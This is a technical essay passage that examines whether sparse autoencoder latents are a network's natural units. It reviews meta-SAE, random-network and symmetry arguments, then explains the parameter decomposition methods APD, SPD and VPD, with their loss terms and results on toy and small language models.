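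Still, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts it lists for a typical latent therefore leave out much of that latent, and what they leave out of "Einstein" could be whatever is specific to Einstein. Latents might also share parts without being made of them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that related features have similar directions because they push the network towards similar outputs. "Einstein" could lie close to "scientist" for that reason and still be a unit of its own. The meta-SAE uses only the geometry of the directions, so it can't show whether later layers use the parts separately. Levinson, who builds on this work, concedes that "Einstein" may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

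Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise analysts to pick the size that suits the task. That seems right for the SAEs they tested, though they studied only two models and none of the very largest dictionaries. This doesn't rule out canonical units, and they don't claim it does. In the colour-and-shape example, the units are stipulated to exist, yet the SAE fails to recover them. If "Einstein" really does divide into "scientist" and "German", that is weak evidence for more basic units. A case against canonical units would have to show that features can be divided without end, or that incompatible ways of dividing them work equally well. The experiments do show that an SAE returning a latent is not enough reason to treat it as a natural unit.

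### Units that are not single directions

Some of the trouble may come from assuming that every feature is a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention a finding by Joshua Engels and others that activations for the names of weekdays form a cycle when reconstructed from one cluster of GPT-2 latents.

Suppose that the seven days sit evenly round a circle in a plane, with day $j$ at

$$
x_j=\big(\cos(2\pi j/7),\ \sin(2\pi j/7)\big)
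$$

An SAE could represent the days of the week with seven latents, one per day, with one active at a time. Or it could use four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, because a latent can't be negative. Up to two would be active at a time, and the axes could be at any angle, as with the identity matrix. The seven-latent version is sparser, so an SAE with enough latents will tend to learn it. But a list of seven separate latents leaves out the arrangement of the points, which encodes that Tuesday follows Monday.

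If the plane is the unit, the choice of axes within it doesn't matter. Such features are called multi-dimensional. They are more of a problem for SAEs than for the idea of natural units, because a network could have a definite set of planes and directions that a dictionary of directions alone would not reveal. However, analysts would still need a way to tell a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that often occur together.

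### Attempts to repair the dictionary

A different training objective might fix failures caused by the sparsity penalty. One such failure is absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one can replace it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once these have their own latents. Matryoshka SAEs train dictionaries of several sizes together, each containing the smaller ones. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so its general latents still have to fire on cases that the larger dictionaries cover with specific ones. This is a sensible remedy for absorption, but it builds a hierarchy into the method, and the analyst chooses the sizes. Finding general and specific latents in such an SAE is therefore weak evidence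 that the network has the same hierarchy.

Levinson attacks combined latents directly, by training an SAE and a meta-SAE at the same time. The main SAE pays a penalty whenever the meta-SAE can easily rebuild one of its directions from shared parts:

$$
p_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)
$$

Here $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $d_i$, and $\sigma$ sets how close the two must be to count. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced a measure of how often latents fire together by 7.5%. An automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Tripling the penalty's weight made latents fire together more than in the ordinary SAE. Levinson's results on Gemma 2 9B are preliminary.

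The case studies are mixed as well. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", and the new method separated "too hot" from "me too". However, the original latent had a higher automated interpretability score (0.727) than either replacement (0.681 and 0.174). The separation looks right to an English speaker, but the scores don't show that the network treats the two uses as separate units.

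Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of SAEs against five criteria for atomic units, including that no two latents should duplicate each other and that each should stand for one concept. The latents that contributed most to the activations were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An average over all latents hides this difference. But they define "atomic" relative to a set of concepts at a level of detail that the analyst fixes beforehand, so an SAE could pass all five criteria without having found natural units in the sense used here.

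### A direct test of atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer the most serious recent defence of the view. They assume that atomic features exist and work out what SAEs of different sizes should then find. A dictionary with too few latents can't hold every atom, but they prove that, with suitable sparsity and well-behaved data, it still recovers the commonest ones. Atom $i$ is safe if

$$
p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j
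$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which it is active, the sum runs over all atoms rarer than the $m$ commonest, and $C$ is a constant. A larger dictionary should keep these atoms and add rarer ones.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the shared portion was at most 15% and typically about 1%. The largest dictionaries were best at recovering general and specific features together, such as the first letter of a word and its first two letters.

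Peng and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is mostly a symptom of allowing too few active latents. In their experiments, a latent for words starting with "a" was easy to find in small dictionaries, got worse in medium ones and came back in the largest. The decline in medium dictionaries disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. The number of active latents may explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries grew more than a hundredfold while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. Peng and colleagues raised theirs from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment with more active latents would be a good way to test this explanation.

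The evidence has weaknesses. Peng and colleagues did not test the inner layers of a model that generates text, which have been the focus of most of the argument about SAEs. They also counted two directions as a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it is loose for two latents supposed to be the same atom. A latent can also persist across dictionary sizes and still be divisible. When Peng and colleagues break the latents of small dictionaries into parts, they use the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms, and they did not test whether those latents can be broken down further.

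## The case for looking in the weights instead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from a large sample of activations. Each activation depends on both the network's weights and the input text, and the sample alone doesn't show which of the two produced a given pattern. A direction that the SAE finds may therefore describe the text more than the network.

Some researchers want to decompose the weights mainly because the weights carry out the computation, while activations are its results. Lee Sharkey, who worked on early SAEs, told Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that splitting the weights focuses on computations "rather than the results of the computations". Goodfire's *Paper Summary* likewise describes SAEs as decoding the inputs and outputs of computations on a dataset, not the model itself.

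Researchers at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Sharkey co-founded, set out the argument in detail in January 2025. They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations help describe the statistical patterns in one layer, for instance by giving the shortest description of its activations in bits. Features of the model are the ones its computations use. One way to look for them is to graph which features help compute which others, and prefer the features that make the graph for the whole network simplest. The group argues that methods that study each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations.

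### Four ways a dictionary can go wrong

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes something from them without using any relation between them. If every input in the data lies on a complicated curve, the activations will trace out a curve too. An SAE may divide that curve into segments with a latent for each, although nothing in the network corresponds to the curve. Text contains far more regularities than a finite network can use, and many of the unused ones will still show up in its activations.

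Even when the network uses the curve, it may divide it differently than an SAE does. An SAE might cover a curve in ten dimensions with 500 latents, each for a short segment. The network might use 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely where later layers need precision. The activations alone don't show where later layers need it. The Apollo group reports such a curve in GPT-2 Small, where SAEs trained on the input to the first layer divide up the model's code for a token's position in the text.

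Using the coloured shapes from the previous section, Leask and colleagues showed that a sparsity penalty can favour "blue square" over "blue" and "square". The Apollo group objects that the network need not use the sparser description, whether that is the combined feature or the separate ones. For example, if three features from one group and three from another are active together, listing them separately takes six latents and listing every pair takes nine. An SAE would then tend to learn the separate features, but later layers might still use the pairs. Tuning the penalty can't show which description the network uses, because that depends on the later layers.

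A network may also need several neurons to compute one quantity. The group's example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates $x^2$, but three neurons are enough to show the difficulty:

$$
x^2\approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)
$$

This is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3. At 1, 2 and 3 the activations are (1,0,0), (2,1,0) and (3,2,1). The next layer reads them only along the direction (1,2,2), so the two dimensions perpendicular to it have no effect on the output. But no activation for $x$ between 0 and 3 comes within 36 degrees of (1,2,2), so a method that looks for directions in which activations lie is unlikely to return it.

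Here an analyst could read (1,2,2) off the output weights. That becomes much harder if a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, because the sets of neurons then have to overlap. Perhaps only one direction in each ten-dimensional subspace matters to later layers, but an SAE could return several directions for every function. These might look meaningful, because each would be active on related inputs, and still interact with the next layer in hopelessly complicated ways.

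### How strong are the replies?

Some researchers replied that several of these failures amount to finding the right features, but broken down differently. If squares and circles are the only shapes, an analyst can add the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on a later layer to get the effect of "red". Knowing that a network represents redness is also useful, whatever form the representation takes.

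The Apollo group answered that the same defence would cover neurons. Neurons describe the activations exactly, and every feature direction is some combination of them, so they too contain the right information broken down differently. A decomposition is supposed to work out which combinations the network uses. The critics responded that people can interpret "red square" far more easily than a list of neuron activations. That is a good response if the aim is to monitor a model, but it doesn't support the claim that SAE latents are natural units, because latents that need regrouping before they match the computation are not the parts the computation uses.

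Others proposed checking each latent's effect on the output, or training the dictionary to preserve that output. This would help with structure that the network ignores. In the $x^2$ example, the gradient of the output (how fast it changes as each neuron's activation changes) is exactly (1,2,2). The group regards such methods as steps in the right direction, but points out that they use information from outside the layer, which the group argues is necessary.

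Using more layers doesn't always solve the problem. If a layer only rotates the curve from the first example, a transcoder can still divide the curve into segments and learn to map each one to its rotated version. The group acknowledged this and said that the usual forms of transcoders share some of the weaknesses of SAEs.

The group also admitted that it had no conclusive argument, and it is unclear how often situations like its toy examples arise in trained language models. The group stipulated the network's features in these examples, so the examples show how an SAE could miss such features, but not that a trained network has them.

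### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Removing what a network learned is a more direct way to check whether SAE features belong to it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random network: the models before training, versions with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, and versions that kept only the trained matrices for reading in and writing out tokens. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that a repeated token produced a different input each time.

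In most of the experiments, the SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the stream had dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and were trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of the text that activated it, then judge from that explanation alone whether markers in other passages were on tokens that activated the latent.

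For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing transformers, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

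Part of the explanation may be that random weights preserve patterns in the text. Suppose that an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A weight matrix $W$ turns it into

$$
Wx=(WD)z
$$

The output is also a sparse combination, with the same strengths $z$ and new directions $WD$. An SAE can find this structure whether or not $W$ has learned anything. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with nonlinearities make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the language-model results.

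A high score on a random network shows that the score doesn't require learning, but not that a trained network's latents are artefacts. Both kinds of network can have a direction for the word "small", and the trained one can also use it. In the random networks, latents tended to fire on one token or a handful, such as "small" or "tasks", while in the trained models they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Some of these broader latents also had high scores, a combination that the random networks lacked. The average score therefore doesn't reflect a difference that training made, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs miss what a model has learned.

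In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized the SAE. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as is typical of real activations, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly those that appeared most often, while the fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

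When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other designs recovered three of the 3,200. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly meet the spark condition at this level of sparsity, so the three designs probably failed because of their search methods, not because the directions were ambiguous.

They then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, so only the encoder could learn when to use them. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and let the dictionary learn. In a looser version, they let the dictionary's directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

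The looser version did surprisingly well. It accounted for 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same design. In another design, its automated interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. It also matched or beat the ordinary SAE on a causal test in which researchers edit latents to try to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

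This comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems. A cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. At that limit, it has a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and 0.6 along a direction chosen by training, so it can still learn a lot. When the dictionary was fully fixed, the share of variance explained fell to 58%, and the score on the causal test was 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. But the fully random dictionary matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70 on a test of how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a programming language. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

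Both papers weaken the evidence that SAE latents are natural units, because many of the usual tests would give similar results if they weren't. Neither shows that looking in the weights would work better.

### Different weights can compute the same function

A serious objection to looking for units in the weights is that different sets of weights can compute the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey symmetries, which are changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same for every input. Engineers use these symmetries. For example, QuaRot, a method cited in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), relies on the freedom to rotate a transformer's residual stream. According to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), any quantity that changes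 under a symmetry is a property of the particular weights and not of the function the network learned. If a decomposition changed under a symmetry, its parts would depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights.

It matters whether such a change alters a decomposition or carries it along. If it carries the decomposition along, each old part has an exact counterpart with the same role among the new weights. None of these works applies the test to a split of the weights, so what follows is a derivation, not a published finding.

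A ReLU neuron with incoming weights (3,4) and outgoing weight 2 computes 7 on the input (1,1) and contributes 14 to the output. If we double its incoming weights to (6,8) and halve its outgoing weight to 1, it computes 14 and still contributes 14. We can split the original incoming weights into (3,0) and (0,4). The same change turns these parts into (6,0) and (0,8), which add up to the new weights. On the input (1,0), the second part contributes nothing in either version, and removing the first part lowers the output by 6 in both.

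The same holds for a whole layer. Write the incoming matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, $W_1=\sum_c u_cv_c^\top$, and let $D$ contain the positive factors by which we rescale the neurons. The new parts are $(Du_c)v_c^\top$, which are still rank-one. Let $\widetilde W_1$ and $\widetilde W_2$ be the incoming and outgoing matrices after we remove or weaken any selection of parts. Then

$$
(\widetilde W_2D^{-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D\widetilde W_1x)=\widetilde W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\widetilde W_1x)
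$$

Every ablation therefore has the same effect before and after the rescaling. The change carries the decomposition along.

Rescaling a neuron's weights may still affect which parts the method finds. Bushnaq and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, minimise a loss with five terms. Four depend only on the network's output and on how many parts each input needs, so they stay the same if the parts are rescaled along with the weights. The remaining term penalises the size of whatever the parts leave out of each weight matrix. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights makes an omission there count four times as much. This has no effect if the parts leave nothing out, but otherwise the method could find slightly different parts.

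Some other ways of splitting a matrix fail the test. The singular value decomposition, a standard method, requires the parts to read along perpendicular directions and write along perpendicular directions. For the 2×2 identity matrix, it allows both the axis split and the diagonal split. If we double the first row, the diagonal parts write along (2,1) and (2,−1), which are not perpendicular, so only the axis split remains. The rescaling changes which splits are allowed, even though the network still computes the same function.

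The queries and keys of an attention head offer another symmetry. A query $W_Qx$ and a key $W_Ky$ determine an attention score through their inner product. If the same matrix $R$ rotates both,

$$
(RW_Qx)\cdot(RW_Ky)=(W_Qx)\cdot(W_Ky)
$$

The rotation $R$ changes the individual coordinates of the query, so they are poor candidates for units. But a rank-one part $uv^\top$ of either matrix becomes $(Ru)v^\top$, which reads the same direction of the input and has the same inner products with the parts of the other matrix. Rotating every part therefore gives a decomposition of the rotated matrix, and because rotations preserve lengths, the penalty for what the parts leave out stays the same. Zhao and colleagues show that the symmetry extends to other invertible matrices if the keys are changed to compensate. Applying these matrices to the parts would also give a decomposition of the transformed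 matrix, but could change the penalty.

The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has less of this freedom. It uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and doubling GELU's input does not exactly double its output. The model's position encoding rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on each token's position, so a shared rotation that mixed different pairs would generally change the attention scores.

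Symmetries cause at least as much trouble for features in the activations. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that rescaling ReLU neurons can arbitrarily change which ones have the most variable activations. Rescaling doesn't change a ranking that multiplies each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights. An SAE trained on the neurons' activations is also sensitive to rescaling, because doubling one neuron's activations makes the same relative error in them count four times as much in the reconstruction loss.

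In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer and more neurons than the function requires, where symmetries can add, duplicate and rescale neurons. Two such networks can compute exactly the same function while the patterns of similarity between their activations are nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest overall size removes this ambiguity. For a network that already exists, this result helps only if training produced such weights.

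A split of the weights can handle duplicated neurons without adding parts. Suppose we replace a neuron with two copies, each with half the original outgoing weights. A rank-one part that wrote to the original neuron can write equally to both copies and remain rank-one. On the output side, one part can likewise read from both. A new neuron with no outgoing weights would add a part on the input side, but that part would be idle on every input.

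The symmetry objection rules out treating individual weights, or the coordinates of a query, as natural units, but not parts defined by what they read and what happens when we remove them. But surviving the objection is not evidence that a decomposition is unique. The identity matrix, for example, can be split along the axes or along the diagonals, and both splits transform consistently under rescaling and rotation.

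### The weights need the inputs too

Few researchers who favour looking in the weights would now ignore activations altogether. Bushnaq and colleagues start from the observation that a network seems to use only some of its weights on any one input. For example, a weight matrix may read from directions in which the current activations have no component, or a ReLU neuron may output zero, so that its outgoing weights have no effect. Which parts of the weights matter therefore depends on the activations, so dividing the weights by use requires running the network on some inputs.

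The meaning of a part also depends on inputs. Weights that separate A from B do the same arithmetic whatever A and B stand for, but someone judging whether a model is safe needs to know what A and B are. It is therefore more defensible to claim that natural units, if there are any, involve both weights and activations. A dictionary of activations is incomplete without the weights, which determine what the network does with those activations, and a list of weights doesn't show when the network uses them.

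This weaker claim gives up part of the original advantage. The 2×2 identity matrix treats all directions alike, so the inputs determined whether it was split along the axes or the diagonals. The curve in the first Apollo example was likewise in the data, and the network makes no use of it. Working with the weights ensures that the parts add up to something the network contains, but patterns in the data can still determine the boundaries between them.

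## How a network's weights are split into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition treats a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors called parameter components. It uses inputs to determine how to separate the components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. Neurons in several layers may together store this fact, but on this view a single vector in parameter space implements it. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while removing the vector would leave the output the same on all other inputs.

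The method has three versions: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025), stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, April 2026). Mostly the same people worked on all three, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire.

### What counts as a mechanism

A network seems to use only some of its weights on any one input. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues start from this observation rather than from a firm idea of what a mechanism is, and look for components with four properties. The components must add up to the network's weights. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each should be simple, in that it involves little computational machinery. Removing any combination of the components that an input doesn't need should leave the output unchanged.

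Let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_C$ be the components, $\theta$ their sum, and $N(x)$ the set that the network needs on input $x$. The last property says that

$$
f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c\in S}\theta_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta)\qquad\text{for every set } S \text{ that contains } N(x)
$$

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show that it isn't enough for the output to survive when all the unneeded components are removed at once, although that would be a much easier requirement. For every data point, someone could invent a component that gives the right output on that point and declare it the only one needed there. They could then add one more component, never needed, equal to the difference between the real weights and the sum of the others. The components would add up to the real weights, each input would need only one, and that one would reproduce the output perfectly. But the components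 would form only a lookup table, which someone could build without examining the inside of the network and which would fail on new data.

The 2×2 identity matrix shows what goes wrong. Take three inputs of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, with the first at (1,0). For each input $x_j$, the rank-one matrix $x_jx_j^\top$ returns $x_j$ exactly. The three matrices add up to 1.5 times the identity, so the leftover component is −0.5 times the identity. For the input (1,0), the output depends on which components remain:

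| Components left in | Output for (1,0) |
|---|---|
| The first only | (1, 0) |
| All three and the leftover | (1, 0) |
| The first and second | (1.25, −0.43) |
| All three, without the leftover | (1.5, 0) |

The network gives the right answer when all of the supposedly unneeded components are removed or when none are, but not when only some are. An analyst who requires the answer to stay right when any subset of the unneeded components is removed has to count several components as needed on every input, so the lookup table loses its apparent advantage.

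The stricter property also lets analysts combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on $x_1$ and another explains it on $x_2$, a network built from both sets should give approximately the right output on both inputs. In the lookup table, by contrast, combining the first two components makes the output wrong on both inputs.

### From attributions to random removal

APD represents each component as a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. For each input, it estimates every component's influence on the output from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as the weights change. It then runs the network again, using the sum of the $k$ components with the greatest estimated influence as the weights. Training adjusts the components to meet three goals: all of them should sum to the original weights, the selected ones should reproduce the original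 output, and each should have low rank. In some experiments, the selected components also had to reproduce some of the network's internal activations, because they could otherwise produce the same output through a different computation.

This took too much memory for anything but very small networks. Splitting a network with 67 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 670 billion numbers. APD was also sensitive to $k$, which an analyst would rarely know in advance, and it relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed completely.

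Bushnaq and colleagues addressed all three problems with SPD. Instead of full vectors, they split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$
W\approx\sum_{c}U_cV_c^\top
$$

Each subcomponent reads along the direction $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. Storing a subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. A mechanism that has rank above one or spans several layers has to be assembled from subcomponents afterwards.

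SPD also replaces the gradients and the fixed $k$ with a learned estimate of causal importance, $g$, for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent in full, and 0 means that an analyst can remove any amount of it. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$
m=g+(1-g)\,r
$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g=1$, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If $g=0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If $g=0.4$, at least 40% of the subcomponent always remains. The masked subcomponents form a new set of weights, and training penalises any difference between their output and the original network's.

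Another penalty pushes every $g$ towards zero. Without it, SPD could keep every $g$ high and never remove anything. Together, the two penalties keep $g$ high only for subcomponents whose removal would do damage. Splitting a needed subcomponent into two halves doesn't reduce the penalty, because the network still needs both halves and the penalty counts each one.

### Adding an adversary

Random masks test only typical combinations of removals, but the definition covers every combination. For example, if 50 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each push the output up by 0.01 and another 50 each push it down by 0.01, random masks would typically shift the output by about 0.03, because most of the effects cancel. Keeping only the 50 that push it up would shift it by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this was a serious problem in practice. When they trained a decomposition using only random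 masks, they could find combinations of supposedly safe removals that made its predictions worse than random ones.

VPD keeps the random masks and adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible. The causal importances limit what it can change, so it can't alter a subcomponent with $g=1$. Training the adversary from scratch at every step would take too much compute, so VPD carries its settings over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per step. An unlimited adversary may be too strict a test, since the 100 small effects above could be harmless noise (a later section discusses how much robustness to require).

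VPD's other main addition deals with subcomponents that do two jobs. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms read along different directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, but write along the same direction $u$. Their sum is still rank-one:

$$
uv_1^\top+uv_2^\top=u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top
$$

A method that only counts how often each subcomponent is needed doesn't favor using separate subcomponents for unrelated computations. One subcomponent needed on eight tokens adds as much to the count as two needed on four tokens each. Some decompositions showed signs of this problem, with one subcomponent taking part in two unrelated computations depending on whether the input activated it positively or negatively.

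They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. With importances of 0 or 1, a subcomponent needed on $n$ tokens adds $n\log_2(1+n)$ to the penalty. One subcomponent used eight times adds about 25.4, while two used four times each add only 18.6 in total, so splitting now lowers the penalty.

The full loss has five terms:

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}+\beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\Delta}
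$$

Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions, which is zero when their probabilities are identical. For a batch of $n$ token positions, let $s_c=\sum_i g_{i,c}^{\,p}$ be the total use of subcomponent $c$, where the positive exponent $p$ falls during training.

| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | $\max_r D$ | Errors under the most damaging masks the adversary finds |
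| Stochastic reconstruction | $D$, averaged over random $r$ | Errors under random masks |
| Importance minimality | $\frac1n\sum_c s_c$ | Needing many subcomponents |
| Frequency minimality | $\frac1n\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$ | Needing the same subcomponent very often |
| Delta penalty | Mean squared entry of $\Delta=W-\sum_c U_cV_c^\top$ | Leaving part of the weights unexplained |

VPD treats the leftover $\Delta$ as one more piece, with its importance fixed at zero. Including it makes the pieces add up exactly to the weights. The adversary can remove $\Delta$ whenever that would do harm, which prevents useful computation from being hidden there.

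A separate network predicts the causal importances from the activations. In VPD, this network is a transformer. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. It only predicts which subcomponents are needed and does not compute the language model's output, so its size doesn't make the subcomponents wrong. But a list of subcomponents is an incomplete explanation as long as it takes such a large network to predict when each one matters.

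### Networks with known parts

Toy networks let researchers compare a decomposition with known or presumed mechanisms. The simplest toy network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* compresses five input features into two dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. One matrix has a column for each feature, and when only one feature is active, the network uses only that feature's column. The paper therefore treats the five columns as the mechanisms. A singular value decomposition of the matrix could not find all five, because it returns at most two parts.

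APD recovered all five columns. The average cosine similarity between the real columns and their closest matches was 0.998, and it was 0.996 in a larger version with 40 features and 10 dimensions. The recovered columns were too short, at 89% of the correct length in the smaller version and 94% in the larger one. The smaller version was also fragile, and APD succeeded on it only after a change in how attributions were calculated.

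The next network takes 100 inputs and computes $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each, although it has only 50 neurons. It does better than a simple solution that gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. When the researchers removed half the components, the output changed only slightly if the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply if they were among those removed. However, some components also partly computed the function for a second input. This was more common in a third network, which spread the same kind of task over two layers.

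SPD recovered the mechanisms in all three networks without shortening them. It also worked on a deeper version of the third network and on a version of the first with an identity matrix added between its two layers, both of which Bushnaq and colleagues had found unmanageably difficult to decompose correctly with APD. Their VPD paper describes separate work in which researchers used SPD to find induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, in a small transformer trained to form such heads.

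Researchers hoped to show that parameter decomposition can handle computation in superposition, where a network computes more functions than it has neurons by relying on only a few being active at once. The network with 100 functions may be a weak test of this. The APD team suspected that it depended less on such sparsity than it should, but they couldn't settle the question, so they chose the name "compressed computation" to avoid claiming too much. If they're right, the result still shows that APD can separate functions that share neurons, but it isn't evidence about computation in superposition.

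These tests are also somewhat circular. The team called the columns of the first network good candidates for its mechanisms because they add up to the weights, few are active at once and each is simple, which are the same criteria that APD optimises. Recovering the columns shows that the search can find components that meet the criteria, an achievement given how difficult the optimisation problem is, but not that the criteria are right. The evidence for that is mainly that the researchers built the tasks out of independent features.

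*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes a toy network, trained to copy a number from one position to another, for which the criteria give the wrong answer. During training, the researchers randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each layer learned to do the job alone. A decomposition designed to use few active parts can then use one layer's mechanism and treat the other's as unnecessary, and it missed many of the attention subcomponents. Erasing this ability from the full network would require finding both mechanisms.

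A related approach uses gradients instead of removals. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, which measures how far a network's output on one input is from a reference output, then calculates how that difference would change with each weight. L3D looks for a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, a few of which are enough to rebuild each gradient. Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on a series of toy networks with well-defined parts and report that it recovered those parts nearly perfectly.

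L3D and VPD can differ on which weights are important because L3D uses gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes to the weights, while VPD is based on removing them completely. When an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its weights make little difference, but removing them could redirect its attention entirely. A gradient would then understate how much the network relies on those weights.

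### Splitting a small language model

The largest test of VPD in the 2026 paper uses the four-layer language model from the discussion of attention heads, trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices inside its layers, which hold about 28 million of its 67 million parameters, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents. It used about 10,000, and an average token position needed 205 of these, or 2.1%.

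The layers differ greatly. The first has 3,709 subcomponents in use and the second only 848. The second layer's query matrix, which could have a rank of up to 768, has just 15. Either most of that matrix does almost nothing on ordinary text, or VPD discards many small contributions that matter together. The model's performance with parts removed suggests at least some of the latter:

| What remains | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
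|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, in full | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All rows below the first exclude the leftover $\Delta$. The last column compares each version's loss with the original model's loss earlier in training. A value of 12% means the original had the same loss after 12% of its training compute. A small increase in loss lowers this percentage a lot because a model improves slowly late in training.

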